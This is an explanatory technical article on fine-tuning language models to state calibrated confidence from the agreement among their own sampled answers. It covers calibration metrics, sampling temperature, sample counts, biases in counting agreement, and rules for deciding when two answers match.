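# Training language models to state confidence from the agreement among their own sampled answers

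## What an agreement label measures

An agreement label is the share of a language model's answers to a question, sampled over many runs, that agree with a given answer. Researchers use these labels to train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right, as in "Yorkshire, 70% confident". Many papers call this stated number verbalized confidence. Without special training, it often has little to do with how often the model is right. One remedy is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example texts that show the desired output. Each example must contain a confidence number, and trainers can use the agreement label for the example's answer.

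This share measures how reliably the model repeats an answer. Most of the argument over the method is about whether that reliability is also a good guide to whether the answer is right.

### The confidence models state without training

Chatbots run on instruction-tuned models, which developers make by taking a base model that has only learnt to continue text and training it to follow requests. They tend to state near-maximum confidence whatever the question. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven small models 524 trivia questions and simply asked for a percentage confidence after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated percentages were 95 or higher, although most of the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Two models never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers. Cacioli used a single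 minimal prompt and tested no models above 9 billion parameters, so larger models or better prompts might give better results.

Some large models do no better. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six commercial models on 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, asking each question three times. When the folder held only the relevant files, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, with an average of 98.5, and 82.9% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence a little more. It placed 97 answers in the top band, of which 95% were right, and 20 in the eighties, of which 65% were right. The question set was small, and Sánchez found that the automatic grader had failed some correct answers because of their wording, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy for GPT-5.6-sol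 is probably somewhat smaller.

There are exceptions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale, and its more confident answers were right more often. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, or between 80% and 100%.

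Instruction tuning seems to cause much of the problem. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning made the models more confident in their answers but barely changed their accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, give one explanation from earlier work, which is that the reward models used to score responses during this training often score confident responses higher, whether right or wrong, so the chatbot learns to respond confidently.

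Ordinary question-answering data does not correct this, because it pairs each question only with a reference answer, the answer that its compilers treat as correct. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model writes the target text, which here is "Yorkshire", with no "70%" to copy. An annotator could not supply the percentage by studying the question, because the right number depends on the model. One model may answer a question correctly nine times in ten while another always gets it wrong. *ConfTuner* (2025) also notes that language models "are not explicitly trained to verbalize their confidence", and trains them to do so without a target percentage for each example. Its training penalty compares the confidence the model gives with whether that one answer was right. This works only where the trainers already know the right answers, which agreement labels do not require.

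### Sampling, calibration and discrimination

A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it picks a token and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can end in different answers. If a model has a 0.7 chance of answering "Yorkshire" when sampled, about seven of ten samples will give that answer, whereas ten greedy runs will all give the same answer.

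Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 70%, about 70 are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

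$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 60 answers and gets 45 right (75%), and states 60% confidence on 40 answers and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Instruction tuning makes calibration much worse by this measure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and asked each to state its confidence, as a percentage, in every option of a set of multiple-choice questions. In all six, the instruction-tuned version in its normal chat format had a higher ECE than the base version. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.41. The base models were also poorly calibrated, with ECEs from 0.17 to 0.52.

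In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and then give each a probability. The average probability was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103, for an ECE of 0.513. Selecting problems by the model's own high estimates favours overestimates, so a random set of problems would probably have shown a smaller gap. The model was better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chances, since the problems it settled had more often than not received higher probabilities than the ones it didn't.

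Discrimination measures that ordering. Its standard score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If two correct answers have confidence 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A model can do well on either ECE or AUROC and badly on the other. If it gives 57% confidence to every answer and gets 57% of them right, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't help a user tell which answers to trust.

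A model can hold information about its errors even when its stated confidence discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers. In a later experiment, Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, measured an AUROC of 0.554 for the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on trivia. A simple linear classifier that read the same model's internal activations reached 0.837 at the best of the positions tried. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this. It reports a correlation of about zero (−0.005) between the confidence in a model's words and the confidence in its token probabilities, across instruction-tuned models, tasks and prompts. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to put into words a signal it already has, which is a more modest aim than teaching it new facts.

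### Three quantities under one name

Papers in this field use the word "self-consistency" for three different numbers. Each is the share of a model's $n$ sampled answers to a question that mean the same as a chosen answer, but the three differ in which answer is chosen.

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) define a consistency score as the share of sampled answers that match the modal answer, which is the most common one when different wordings count as the same answer. Each question gets one score, which applies only to its modal answer.

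Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compare with whichever answer needs a confidence. For a question $x$ and an answer $a$ they define

$$s^{\star}(x,a) = \mathbb{P}(A' \equiv a \mid x),$$

the probability that a fresh, independent response to $x$ contains an answer $A'$ equivalent to $a$. This probability is the agreement rate of $a$. The share in a finite set of samples only estimates it, and an agreement label is a confidence target that trainers compute from that estimate. Minority answers have agreement rates too, and the modal share is simply the estimate for the modal answer. The definition also stretches to long texts. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) breaks a long response into single claims, checks each claim against further samples, and takes as its confidence the number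 of samples that support the claim divided by the number of samples.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, compare with the reference answer $a^{\star}$. With $K$ samples $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(K)}$ for a question $q$ they compute

$$\hat{p}(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\bigl[a^{(i)} = a^{\star}\bigr],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A plainer name is sampled accuracy, though Jang and colleagues, like Cacioli in the Gemma experiment, train on it as a form of self-consistency.

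Computing the modal share, or the agreement rate of a particular answer, requires only the samples and a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing, so it can be done for any question, including one whose answer nobody knows. Sampled accuracy, by contrast, requires an answer key. Someone who reads "self-consistency labels" in a paper's abstract cannot tell from the phrase whether the method would work on questions without known answers.

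The shared name can also mislead readers about how well agreement predicts correctness. Cacioli reports that ten-sample self-consistency predicted Gemma's correctness with an AUROC of 0.999. But that score counted correct samples, which requires the answer key, so a nearly perfect result was to be expected. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, measured agreement without a key, from three additional samples per question, and got AUROCs of 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for another. The models and sample sizes differ, so the gap between these figures doesn't isolate the effect of the key, but it is still a reason to check what each figure measures before comparing them.

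### An invented example

A dataset gives Yorkshire as the reference answer to the question "In which English county was Henry I born?" Suppose a model answers ten times, giving Yorkshire seven times, Normandy twice and Wiltshire once. These samples, and those for the next question, are made up. Grouping is by meaning, so "Yorkshire", "in Yorkshire" and "the county of Yorkshire" count as one answer, though the rules for grouping can be less obvious in other cases.

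The second question is "Which planet is closest to Earth, averaged over time?" The reference answer is Mercury. Venus comes closer to Earth than Mercury ever does, but it also spends long stretches on the far side of the Sun, so its average distance is greater. Suppose nine of the ten samples give Venus and one gives Mars.

| Quantity | Henry I | Closest planet |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving the modal answer | 0.7 (Yorkshire) | 0.9 (Venus) |
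| Share agreeing with a particular answer | Yorkshire 0.7, Normandy 0.2, Wiltshire 0.1 | Venus 0.9, Mars 0.1 |
| Share matching the reference answer | 0.7 | 0 |
| Answer key needed | only for the last share | only for the last share |

For Henry I, the modal answer is the reference answer, so the modal share and the sampled accuracy are both 0.7. The three meanings are easiest to confuse in cases like this.

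Suppose the trainers want a training example from one of the samples that gave Normandy. Its agreement label is 2/10, counting the sample itself among the ten, so the example would read "Normandy, 20% confident". (Zollo and colleagues compare the sample only with the other nine, which gives 1/9, or about 11%.) The modal share, 0.7, doesn't apply because it is the share of a different answer. Sampled accuracy is also 0.7, and using it as the label would teach the model to write "Normandy, 70% confident". But sampled accuracy is the chance that a new attempt at the question will succeed, not the chance that this particular answer is right.

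On the planet question, the agreement label for Venus is 0.9, so fine-tuning on it teaches the model to write "90% confident" after a false statement. Using sampled accuracy as the label would have prevented this. Someone who saw only the ten samples would have no reason to suspect Venus, because a model that had the fact right could show the same agreement. Zollo and colleagues treat self-consistency as a proxy that tracks correctness on average across many questions, and they say explicitly that it is not a probability of correctness. The proxy can still work on average despite some cases like Venus, depending on how often a model repeats its errors.

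### From voting to a training target

Agreement among sampled answers was first used to improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) worked with models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The usual practice had been to decode one such chain greedily. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains for each question and chose the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They reasoned that a problem with one correct answer usually has several valid routes to it, while chains that contain a mistake are less likely to reach the same answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training.

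Wang and colleagues' "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" suggests, almost as an aside, reading low agreement among sampled answers as a sign of low confidence. On GSM8K, the percentage of samples that agreed with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy. Agreement was a better guide to correctness than the length-adjusted probabilities that PaLM-540B assigned to its sampled solutions, which were so close together that they barely separated right solutions from wrong ones.

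In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven models on nine reasoning datasets and found that confidence derived from agreement among samples had lower calibration error than existing methods that adjust confidence after the fact. More samples, larger models and written-out reasoning improved calibration, while instruction tuning made it harder to achieve. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) later named the assumption behind all such methods, which is that an answer that recurs across samples is more likely to be correct than one that differs from the rest.

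A model's stated confidence sometimes separates right answers from wrong ones better than agreement does. On the 100 trivia questions of Meyer and colleagues, the same two models' stated confidence reached AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 without training, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. Part of the difference may come from the small number of samples, since three comparisons allow only four possible scores and many right and wrong answers therefore tie. The result is also uncertain because one model gave only nine wrong answers and the other only eight. Still, a team with a similar model should test its stated confidence before paying for agreement labels, because training on agreement could make that confidence worse if agreement is the weaker signal.

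Wang and colleagues proposed using self-consistency to produce better fine-tuning data, so that a model would answer more accurately in a single run. Later work used the same approach to train models to state their confidence. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) samples a model's answers, calculates a calibrated confidence for each, appends it in words such as "with very high confidence", and fine-tunes the model on the result. Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state a numerical confidence derived from the consistency of ten sampled answers. Before training, both models' stated confidence clustered around 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

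Training a model to state its confidence moves the sampling from the time of use to the training stage. Without that training, estimating confidence from ten samples means generating ten answers to every question, which is slow and, for a commercial model, ten times the price. The trained model gives its answer and its confidence in one pass. Ten samples on each of 2,000 training questions, the scale of Cacioli's Gemma experiment, come to 20,000 generations. Sampling at the time of use takes nine extra generations per question, so training requires fewer generations overall after roughly 2,200 questions, leaving aside the computation for fine-tuning. Zollo and colleagues' method needs even less initial sampling, as few as two responses per training question, because the errors in such crude estimates average out over many questions. However, it fits a separate calibrator to the model's outputs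 and does not teach the model to write the number itself.

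## Sampling the answers and estimating the agreement rate

An agreement rate describes a model under particular sampling conditions. If the trainers change the prompt, the temperature or the amount of reasoning allowed, the same model may repeat "Yorkshire" more or less often, which changes the label even though the model has learnt nothing new. The number of samples affects how closely the share of matching answers estimates the agreement rate, but not the rate itself.

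### Prompt and temperature

The agreement rate depends on the exact text the model receives, so trainers should sample with the same prompt that the finished model will receive in use. The prompt also has to produce an answer that a program can find. Zollo and colleagues told every model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a marked box. Three of their nine models followed this format so unreliably on question-answering tasks that the experiments used them only for mathematics.

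Trainers must also decide whether to count samples that contain no readable answer. If six of ten samples agree, three differ and one is blank, the agreement rate is 0.60 with the blank included and 0.67 without it. Including the blank makes sense if users would see such failures, but not if the software would try again.

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before the software draws a token. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score (its logit) for token $i$, the probability of drawing that token at temperature $T$ is

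$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At $T = 1$, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding and agreement reaches 100%.

Suppose an answer is a single token, and at $T = 1$ the model gives Yorkshire a probability of 0.7 and Normandy 0.3. Yorkshire's agreement rate is then 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.77 at 0.7 and 0.60 at 2. Each is the true rate at its temperature, so drawing more samples won't make the rates converge.

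*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature divides every logit by the same constant and therefore never changes the ranking of the possible next tokens. It only sharpens or flattens the distribution of their probabilities. Over a long answer, however, the changes at each step compound, so the ranking of whole answers can still shift.

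Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured how sampling temperature affects agreement in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. They drew ten answers to each of 296 questions at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The most common answer's average share fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest, but accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, above which the model began to produce malformed output. Labels from the lowest temperatures would have made the model look far too confident, and labels from the highest would have made it look slightly underconfident.

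The best temperature differs between models. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, studied four "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe in words what is happening inside another model. Each oracle had to name a word that the other model had learnt to hide, and its confidence was the share of 20 samples that gave its most common answer. At a temperature of 0.3, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.334 to 0.613. The temperature with the lowest error was different for each oracle (1.0, 1.3, 1.75 and 2.0). However, the oracle that was best calibrated at 2.0 was less accurate there, naming the right word 17% of the time, compared with 23% at 0.3.

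*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which studied models that grade other models' answers, found the lowest calibration error at a temperature of 0.7 for most models and the highest at zero. Zollo and colleagues saw little difference between 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 when they tested two models, but they covered a much narrower range than Sarfati and colleagues. These results don't support using a single temperature for every model.

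Torrielli and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1.0 when trainers have no known answers, because it never did very badly on any of their oracles. With a few known answers, trainers can choose the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy. In the secret-word task, five known words were enough to get close to the best result.

Trainers can sample answers at a different temperature from the one users run the model at, but they need to keep their settings the same for every question. Zollo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which the model's developers recommend, for the answer that needed a confidence, and 0.7 for the answers they compared it with, to get more variety.

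### Reasoning before the answer

If a model reasons before it answers, each sample has its own chain of reasoning, and the agreement rate of "Yorkshire" is the total probability of all the chains that end in Yorkshire. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) notes that there are far too many possible chains to add up their probabilities directly. Sampling is the practical way to estimate the total.

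Reasoning can make a model more consistent in its answers without making it much more accurate. Sarfati and colleagues took a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecasting model and forced it to answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section. On 67% of the test questions, the immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, but it concentrated more probability on the leading answer for about two-thirds of the questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

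Sarfati and colleagues read these probabilities after a single finished chain, whereas agreement compares answers from separate chains. If the model gives Yorkshire a high probability after one chain and Normandy a high probability after the next, it looks certain each time, but the agreement is low. Agreement can therefore reveal uncertainty that the probabilities at the end of a chain don't show, though it can't help when every chain leads to the same mistake.

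The earlier experiments by Lyu and colleagues were more favourable to reasoning. Agreement was better calibrated in larger models when they explained their steps first, but not in several of the smaller ones. The difference from the forecasting study probably comes from the tasks. Reasoning can produce the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it can't supply a fact about a future event that is missing from both the prompt and the model. When the immediate answer in the forecasting study was wrong, the model had usually given the right one little or no probability.

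Trainers should therefore sample direct answers if they want the model to answer directly, and full reasoning chains if they want it to reason first, even though chains use many more tokens. The Qwen3 models that Zollo and colleagues tested averaged 534 to 1,741 tokens per response on questions that mostly have answers of a few words. At 1,741 tokens per response, sampling ten responses to each of 2,000 questions takes about 35 million tokens.

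### How many samples

If the true agreement rate is $s$ and the trainers compare an answer with $N$ independent samples, the share that agree has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. At $s = 0.7$ it is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.05 with 100, and halving it takes four times as many samples. If a model has a 0.7 chance of answering "Yorkshire", ten samples contain exactly seven Yorkshires only 27% of the time. The share of Yorkshires is 0.5 or lower, or 0.9 or higher, 30% of the time.

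The error is smaller when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, as it is for most questions with some models. Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B got either all ten samples right or all ten wrong on 84.6% of 2,000 trivia questions. For most questions in such a set, ten samples are enough to tell whether the rate is high or low, and the error is mainly in the other questions. But ten identical answers don't prove that the rate is 1. A model with a 0.9 chance of giving an answer will give it ten times in a row 35% of the time.

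Lyu and colleagues found that calibration gains mostly levelled off after 15 to 20 samples and that three to five already helped a good deal. Torrielli and colleagues recomputed confidence from the first few of their 20 samples. For one oracle, calibration error fell from 0.240 with three samples to 0.131 with five, 0.069 with ten and 0.057 with all 20. For another, it was slightly lower with ten samples than with 20. These scores average over many questions, so errors on single questions partly cancel, and a good score with ten samples doesn't mean that each ten-sample label is accurate.

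Published settings differ in all these respects:

| Work | Samples per question | Temperature | Samples compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 10 | 1.0 | Modal answer |
| Cacioli | 10 | 0.7 | Reference answer |
| Lyu and colleagues | 40 | 0.4 | Modal answer |
| Torrielli and colleagues | 20 | 0.3 to 2.0 | Modal answer |
| Sarfati and colleagues | 10 | 0.2 to 2.0 | Modal answer |
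| Zollo and colleagues | 2 or 5 in the main results | 0.6, then 0.7 | One sampled answer |

The table shows why labels from different projects shouldn't be combined. In the single-token example above, Yorkshire would have an agreement rate of 0.70 at the temperature Steyvers and colleagues used and 0.89 at the one Lyu and colleagues used.

### Two ways to overstate agreement

Sampling error makes some labels too high and others too low. Two common ways of counting agreement make labels only too high, so these errors don't average out, however many questions the trainers label.

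One is to count an answer among its own supporters. Suppose the trainers pick one of ten samples as the answer for a training example, and its true agreement rate is 0.3. The sample always matches itself, and each of the other nine matches it with probability 0.3, so the expected share is (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 0.37. In general the expected share is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{N}.$$

Counting a sampled answer as a match for itself inflates its agreement rate, especially for rare answers. With ten samples, even an answer that the model would never give again gets a label of 10%. Leave-one-out counting removes this bias by comparing the answer only with the other nine samples. For an answer that the model gives 30% of the time, the expected share of matches is then 2.7/9 = 0.3.

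This matters for any method that uses the same samples both as the answers to label and as the samples to check them against, as *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does to save computation. The reuse does no harm if the method leaves each answer out of its own count. The problem doesn't arise when the answer comes from elsewhere, such as a separate greedy run.

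The other bias comes from choosing the largest cluster after seeing the counts. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer Yorkshire or Normandy, so each has a true rate of 0.5. Ten samples split five to five only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise the modal share is above 0.5, so its expected value is about 0.62. Leaving one sample out of the count lowers this only to about 0.58, because the trainers still pick whichever answer came out ahead. Choosing the answer with one batch of samples and measuring its agreement rate with a fresh batch removes this bias.

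Both biases shrink as the number of samples grows:

| Samples | Standard error at a true rate of 0.7 | Expected share at a true rate of 0.3, counting the answer itself | Expected modal share for a true 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The modal share overestimates the true rate most when the model's answers vary most. If the model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, the expected modal share of ten samples is 0.71, close to the true rate of 0.70. If ten answers are equally likely, each has a true rate of 0.1, but the expected modal share is about 0.27. Steyvers and colleagues use the modal share of ten samples as the label, so labels like theirs will tend to be too high on the questions where the model should learn to state low confidence.

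The most common answer in a small sample may also not be the one the model gives most often. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give the example of a model that chooses the right one of two answers 60% of the time. It takes 40 samples for the majority to be right 90% of the time. With ten samples, and ties broken at random, the majority would be right only about 73% of the time. In the other 27%, the label would be for the answer the model gives less often.

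Trainers can check how much the number of samples affects their own labels without much extra sampling. Taubenfeld and colleagues drew 30 samples per question once, then took many random subsets of different sizes from that pool. Doing the same for a few hundred questions would show how much the labels change between five, ten and 20 samples.

### Agreement, entropy and the gap between the top two answers

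The leading answer's share of the samples does not show how the remaining samples are spread. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two invented distributions over ten possible answers. The top answer has 50% of the samples in both. In the first, the second answer has 49% and the other eight divide the last 1%. In the second, the other nine answers divide the remaining half equally. Agreement is 0.5 in both cases, although the top two answers are nearly tied in the first and the top answer is far ahead in the second.

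They compare agreement with two alternatives. One is the gap between the shares of the first and second answers. The other uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With $m$ distinct answers whose shares are $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the entropy-based confidence is

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i}{\log m}.$$

It is 0 when all the answers that occur are equally common, and approaches 1 when nearly all samples agree. (If only one answer occurs, $\log m$ is zero, and the natural value is 1.) Here are the three measures for Lyu and colleagues' two distributions and for the invented samples about Henry I and the closest planet:

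| Distribution | Agreement | Gap | Entropy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 49%, rest divided among eight | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 50%, rest divided among nine | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Henry I: 7, 2 and 1 of ten | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Closest planet: 9 and 1 of ten | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Both alternatives separate the 50/49 split from the clear favourite, but they rank the two in opposite orders. The gap is much smaller for the 50/49 split, while the entropy-based confidence is higher, because nearly all the samples fall on two of the ten answers. That confidence is even higher than for the planet question, where nine of ten samples agree. The formula compares the spread with the maximum possible for the number of distinct answers that occurred, so one differing sample among ten lowers the confidence from 1 to 0.53.

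Lyu and colleagues evaluated the measures with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. Agreement scored best for most of the open models and for Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. For Codex, agreement scored 0.151, the gap 0.159 and entropy 0.175. For GPT-4, the gap scored slightly better, at 0.114 against 0.116 for entropy and 0.119 for agreement. All these models are now several generations old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

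The choice of definition still matters for the label, because only agreement estimates the probability that a fresh sample will repeat a given answer. The gap and the entropy-based confidence describe the whole set of samples, so they don't give a minority answer such as Normandy its own score, and a figure of 0.27 can't be read directly as "27% confident". They could still help rank questions or serve as inputs to a correction that uses known answers.

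### Pooling single comparisons across questions

All the methods so far are designed to estimate the agreement rate well on every question. Zollo, Wang and Zemel's Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC) instead estimates the average rate for groups of similar answers.

For each question, the model produces one answer, the anchor, and then a second, independent answer, the probe. A matching rule records $B = 1$ if the two agree and $B = 0$ if they don't. Zollo and colleagues call the anchor's true agreement rate $S$. If $S$ is 0.7, then $B$ is 1 with probability 0.7, so its expected value is exactly $S$. But a single $B$ is almost useless as an estimate of $S$ for that question, because its standard error is 0.46.

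The next ingredient is a score $U$ that a program can compute from the question and the anchor alone, for instance the average probability of the anchor's tokens. Now take all the questions whose anchors have about the same score. The average of $B$ over this group estimates the average of $S$ over the group:

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U].$$

For every question and anchor, $B$ equals $S$ on average, and this stays true after averaging over any group that the trainers form without looking at the probe. If 200 answers with similar scores have an average agreement rate of 0.7 and each is compared once, about 140 comparisons will match, and the standard error of the group's share is only about 0.03. For the same number of generations, many questions with one comparison each give a better estimate of this average than few questions with many comparisons, because extra samples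 on one question give no information about how the others differ from it.

Neither upward bias arises, because the anchor is not counted as one of its own probes, and it is the answer the model gave rather than one chosen for being the most common.

BASC uses isotonic regression to turn these averages into confidences, fitting a curve that never falls as the score rises. The procedure starts with each score in its own block and merges neighbouring blocks when the one with lower scores has higher average agreement. Each final block's average agreement becomes the confidence for every score in it. In use, the model answers once, and a program computes the score and looks up the confidence without a probe.

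Zollo and colleagues prove that the resulting calibration error, measured against agreement, goes to zero as the number of questions grows, even if the score is poor. The bound is loose for the few hundred questions they used, and it covers only agreement. How well the confidence matches correctness depends on how well agreement matches correctness.

They tested nine reasoning models on two mathematics datasets and six of the nine on three question-answering datasets, which makes 36 combinations. Each dataset contributed 1,000 questions, with 40% for fitting and 60% for testing. Besides token probabilities, they tried a score that a simple classifier learns from the model's internal activations, trained on the same kind of yes/no comparisons. The averages, measured against correct answers, were:

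| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence, untrained | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| BASC with learned score, two samples | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| BASC with learned score, five samples | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Agreement with 100 samples on each test question | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Same two-stage method with known answers | 0.051 | 0.732 |

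Using five samples instead of two improved discrimination slightly but didn't change calibration. Direct agreement with 100 samples discriminated far better than any version of BASC, because a group average doesn't show how much the model's answers vary on a particular question. On calibration, BASC matched direct agreement overall. With two samples, it was slightly worse on mathematics (0.046 against 0.037) and better on question answering (0.119 against 0.144), probably because answers whose agreement rate is too high partly offset those whose rate is too low within a group.

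BASC with the learned score, using 800 generations in all, was better calibrated than linear models that Zollo and colleagues trained on ordinary agreement shares from 8,000 generations. But much of this advantage came from the isotonic step, which the linear models lacked. Without that step, the calibration error of BASC's learned score roughly doubled. When both kinds of model had the isotonic step, the yes/no training still gave better discrimination with ten or fewer samples per question.

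The method is less dependable on unfamiliar questions. When the fitting and test questions came from different languages or datasets, the average calibration error with the learned score and two samples rose to 0.110, still lower than the 0.175 for raw token probabilities. The version based on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when it was fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another (0.140 against 0.101).

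BASC trains a separate predictor, but its central idea suggests that trainers of a model that writes its own confidence could label more questions with fewer samples each. Pooling across questions would average out random error, but not the bias from counting an answer as agreeing with itself. With two samples, that bias turns a true agreement rate of 0.3 into an expected estimate of 0.65.

The other limit comes from how language models learn text. BASC's predictor outputs a number, and training moves that number towards the average of the yes/no results. A language model instead learns a probability for each possible piece of text. Suppose a group of similar answers has an agreement rate of 0.7, and the trainers label each answer from a single comparison. About 70% of the training examples will end in "100% confident" and 30% in "0% confident". The model learns to write "100%" with a probability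 of about 0.7, but greedy decoding then writes "100%" every time, so the user never sees the correct figure in the token probabilities.

Labels from ten samples avoid most of this problem because they mostly fall near 70%. With less compute, trainers could instead do the averaging before fine-tuning. They could fit a predictor such as BASC on single comparisons, use it to give every training answer a confidence, and write that number into the examples. Zollo and colleagues did not try this, and the labels would have the predictor's weaker discrimination.

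## Deciding whether two answers agree

Before trainers can count agreement, they need a rule for deciding when two answers match. The earlier samples about Henry I were easy to group because each distinct answer named a different place. Suppose instead the model answers "Yorkshire" five times, "Selby, Yorkshire" twice, "Normandy" twice and "Wiltshire" once. Selby is a town in Yorkshire, so "Yorkshire" has an agreement rate of 0.7 if the rule counts "Selby, Yorkshire" as a match and 0.5 if it doesn't. The same ten samples can therefore teach a model to write "Yorkshire, 70% confident" or "Yorkshire, 50% confident". For simplicity, assume the answer in the training example comes from a separate greedy run, so that all ten samples are independent comparisons.

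### Comparing the text

The rule that takes the least compute is to check whether two answers are the same string of characters. This is enough for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. It also works for most numerical answers once a program has converted them to values, so that "1,000" matches "1000" and "1/2" matches "0.5".

In free-form answers, string matching undercounts agreement because it treats every difference in wording as a difference in meaning. Text normalization removes trivial differences before comparison, typically by converting everything to lower case and stripping punctuation, articles and stock openings such as "the county of". This matches "Yorkshire." with "in Yorkshire", but not with "Selby, Yorkshire", and it can't match an acronym with the full name. Normalization can also erase real differences, since stripping all punctuation turns 1.5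 into 15.

A looser approach accepts answers that share enough words. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) used such a rule to grade a model's answers against reference answers. The rule computes a score based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and accepts scores above 0.3. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it marked 50.6% of a 30-billion-parameter model's answers as correct, compared with 39.4% for exact matching. On CoQA, where questions are about a passage and the answers are longer, the figures were 82.4% and 64.6%. Most of the extra matches were probably real, because the looser rule agreed with hand grading on 96% of the TriviaQA answers checked and 89% of the CoQA ones.

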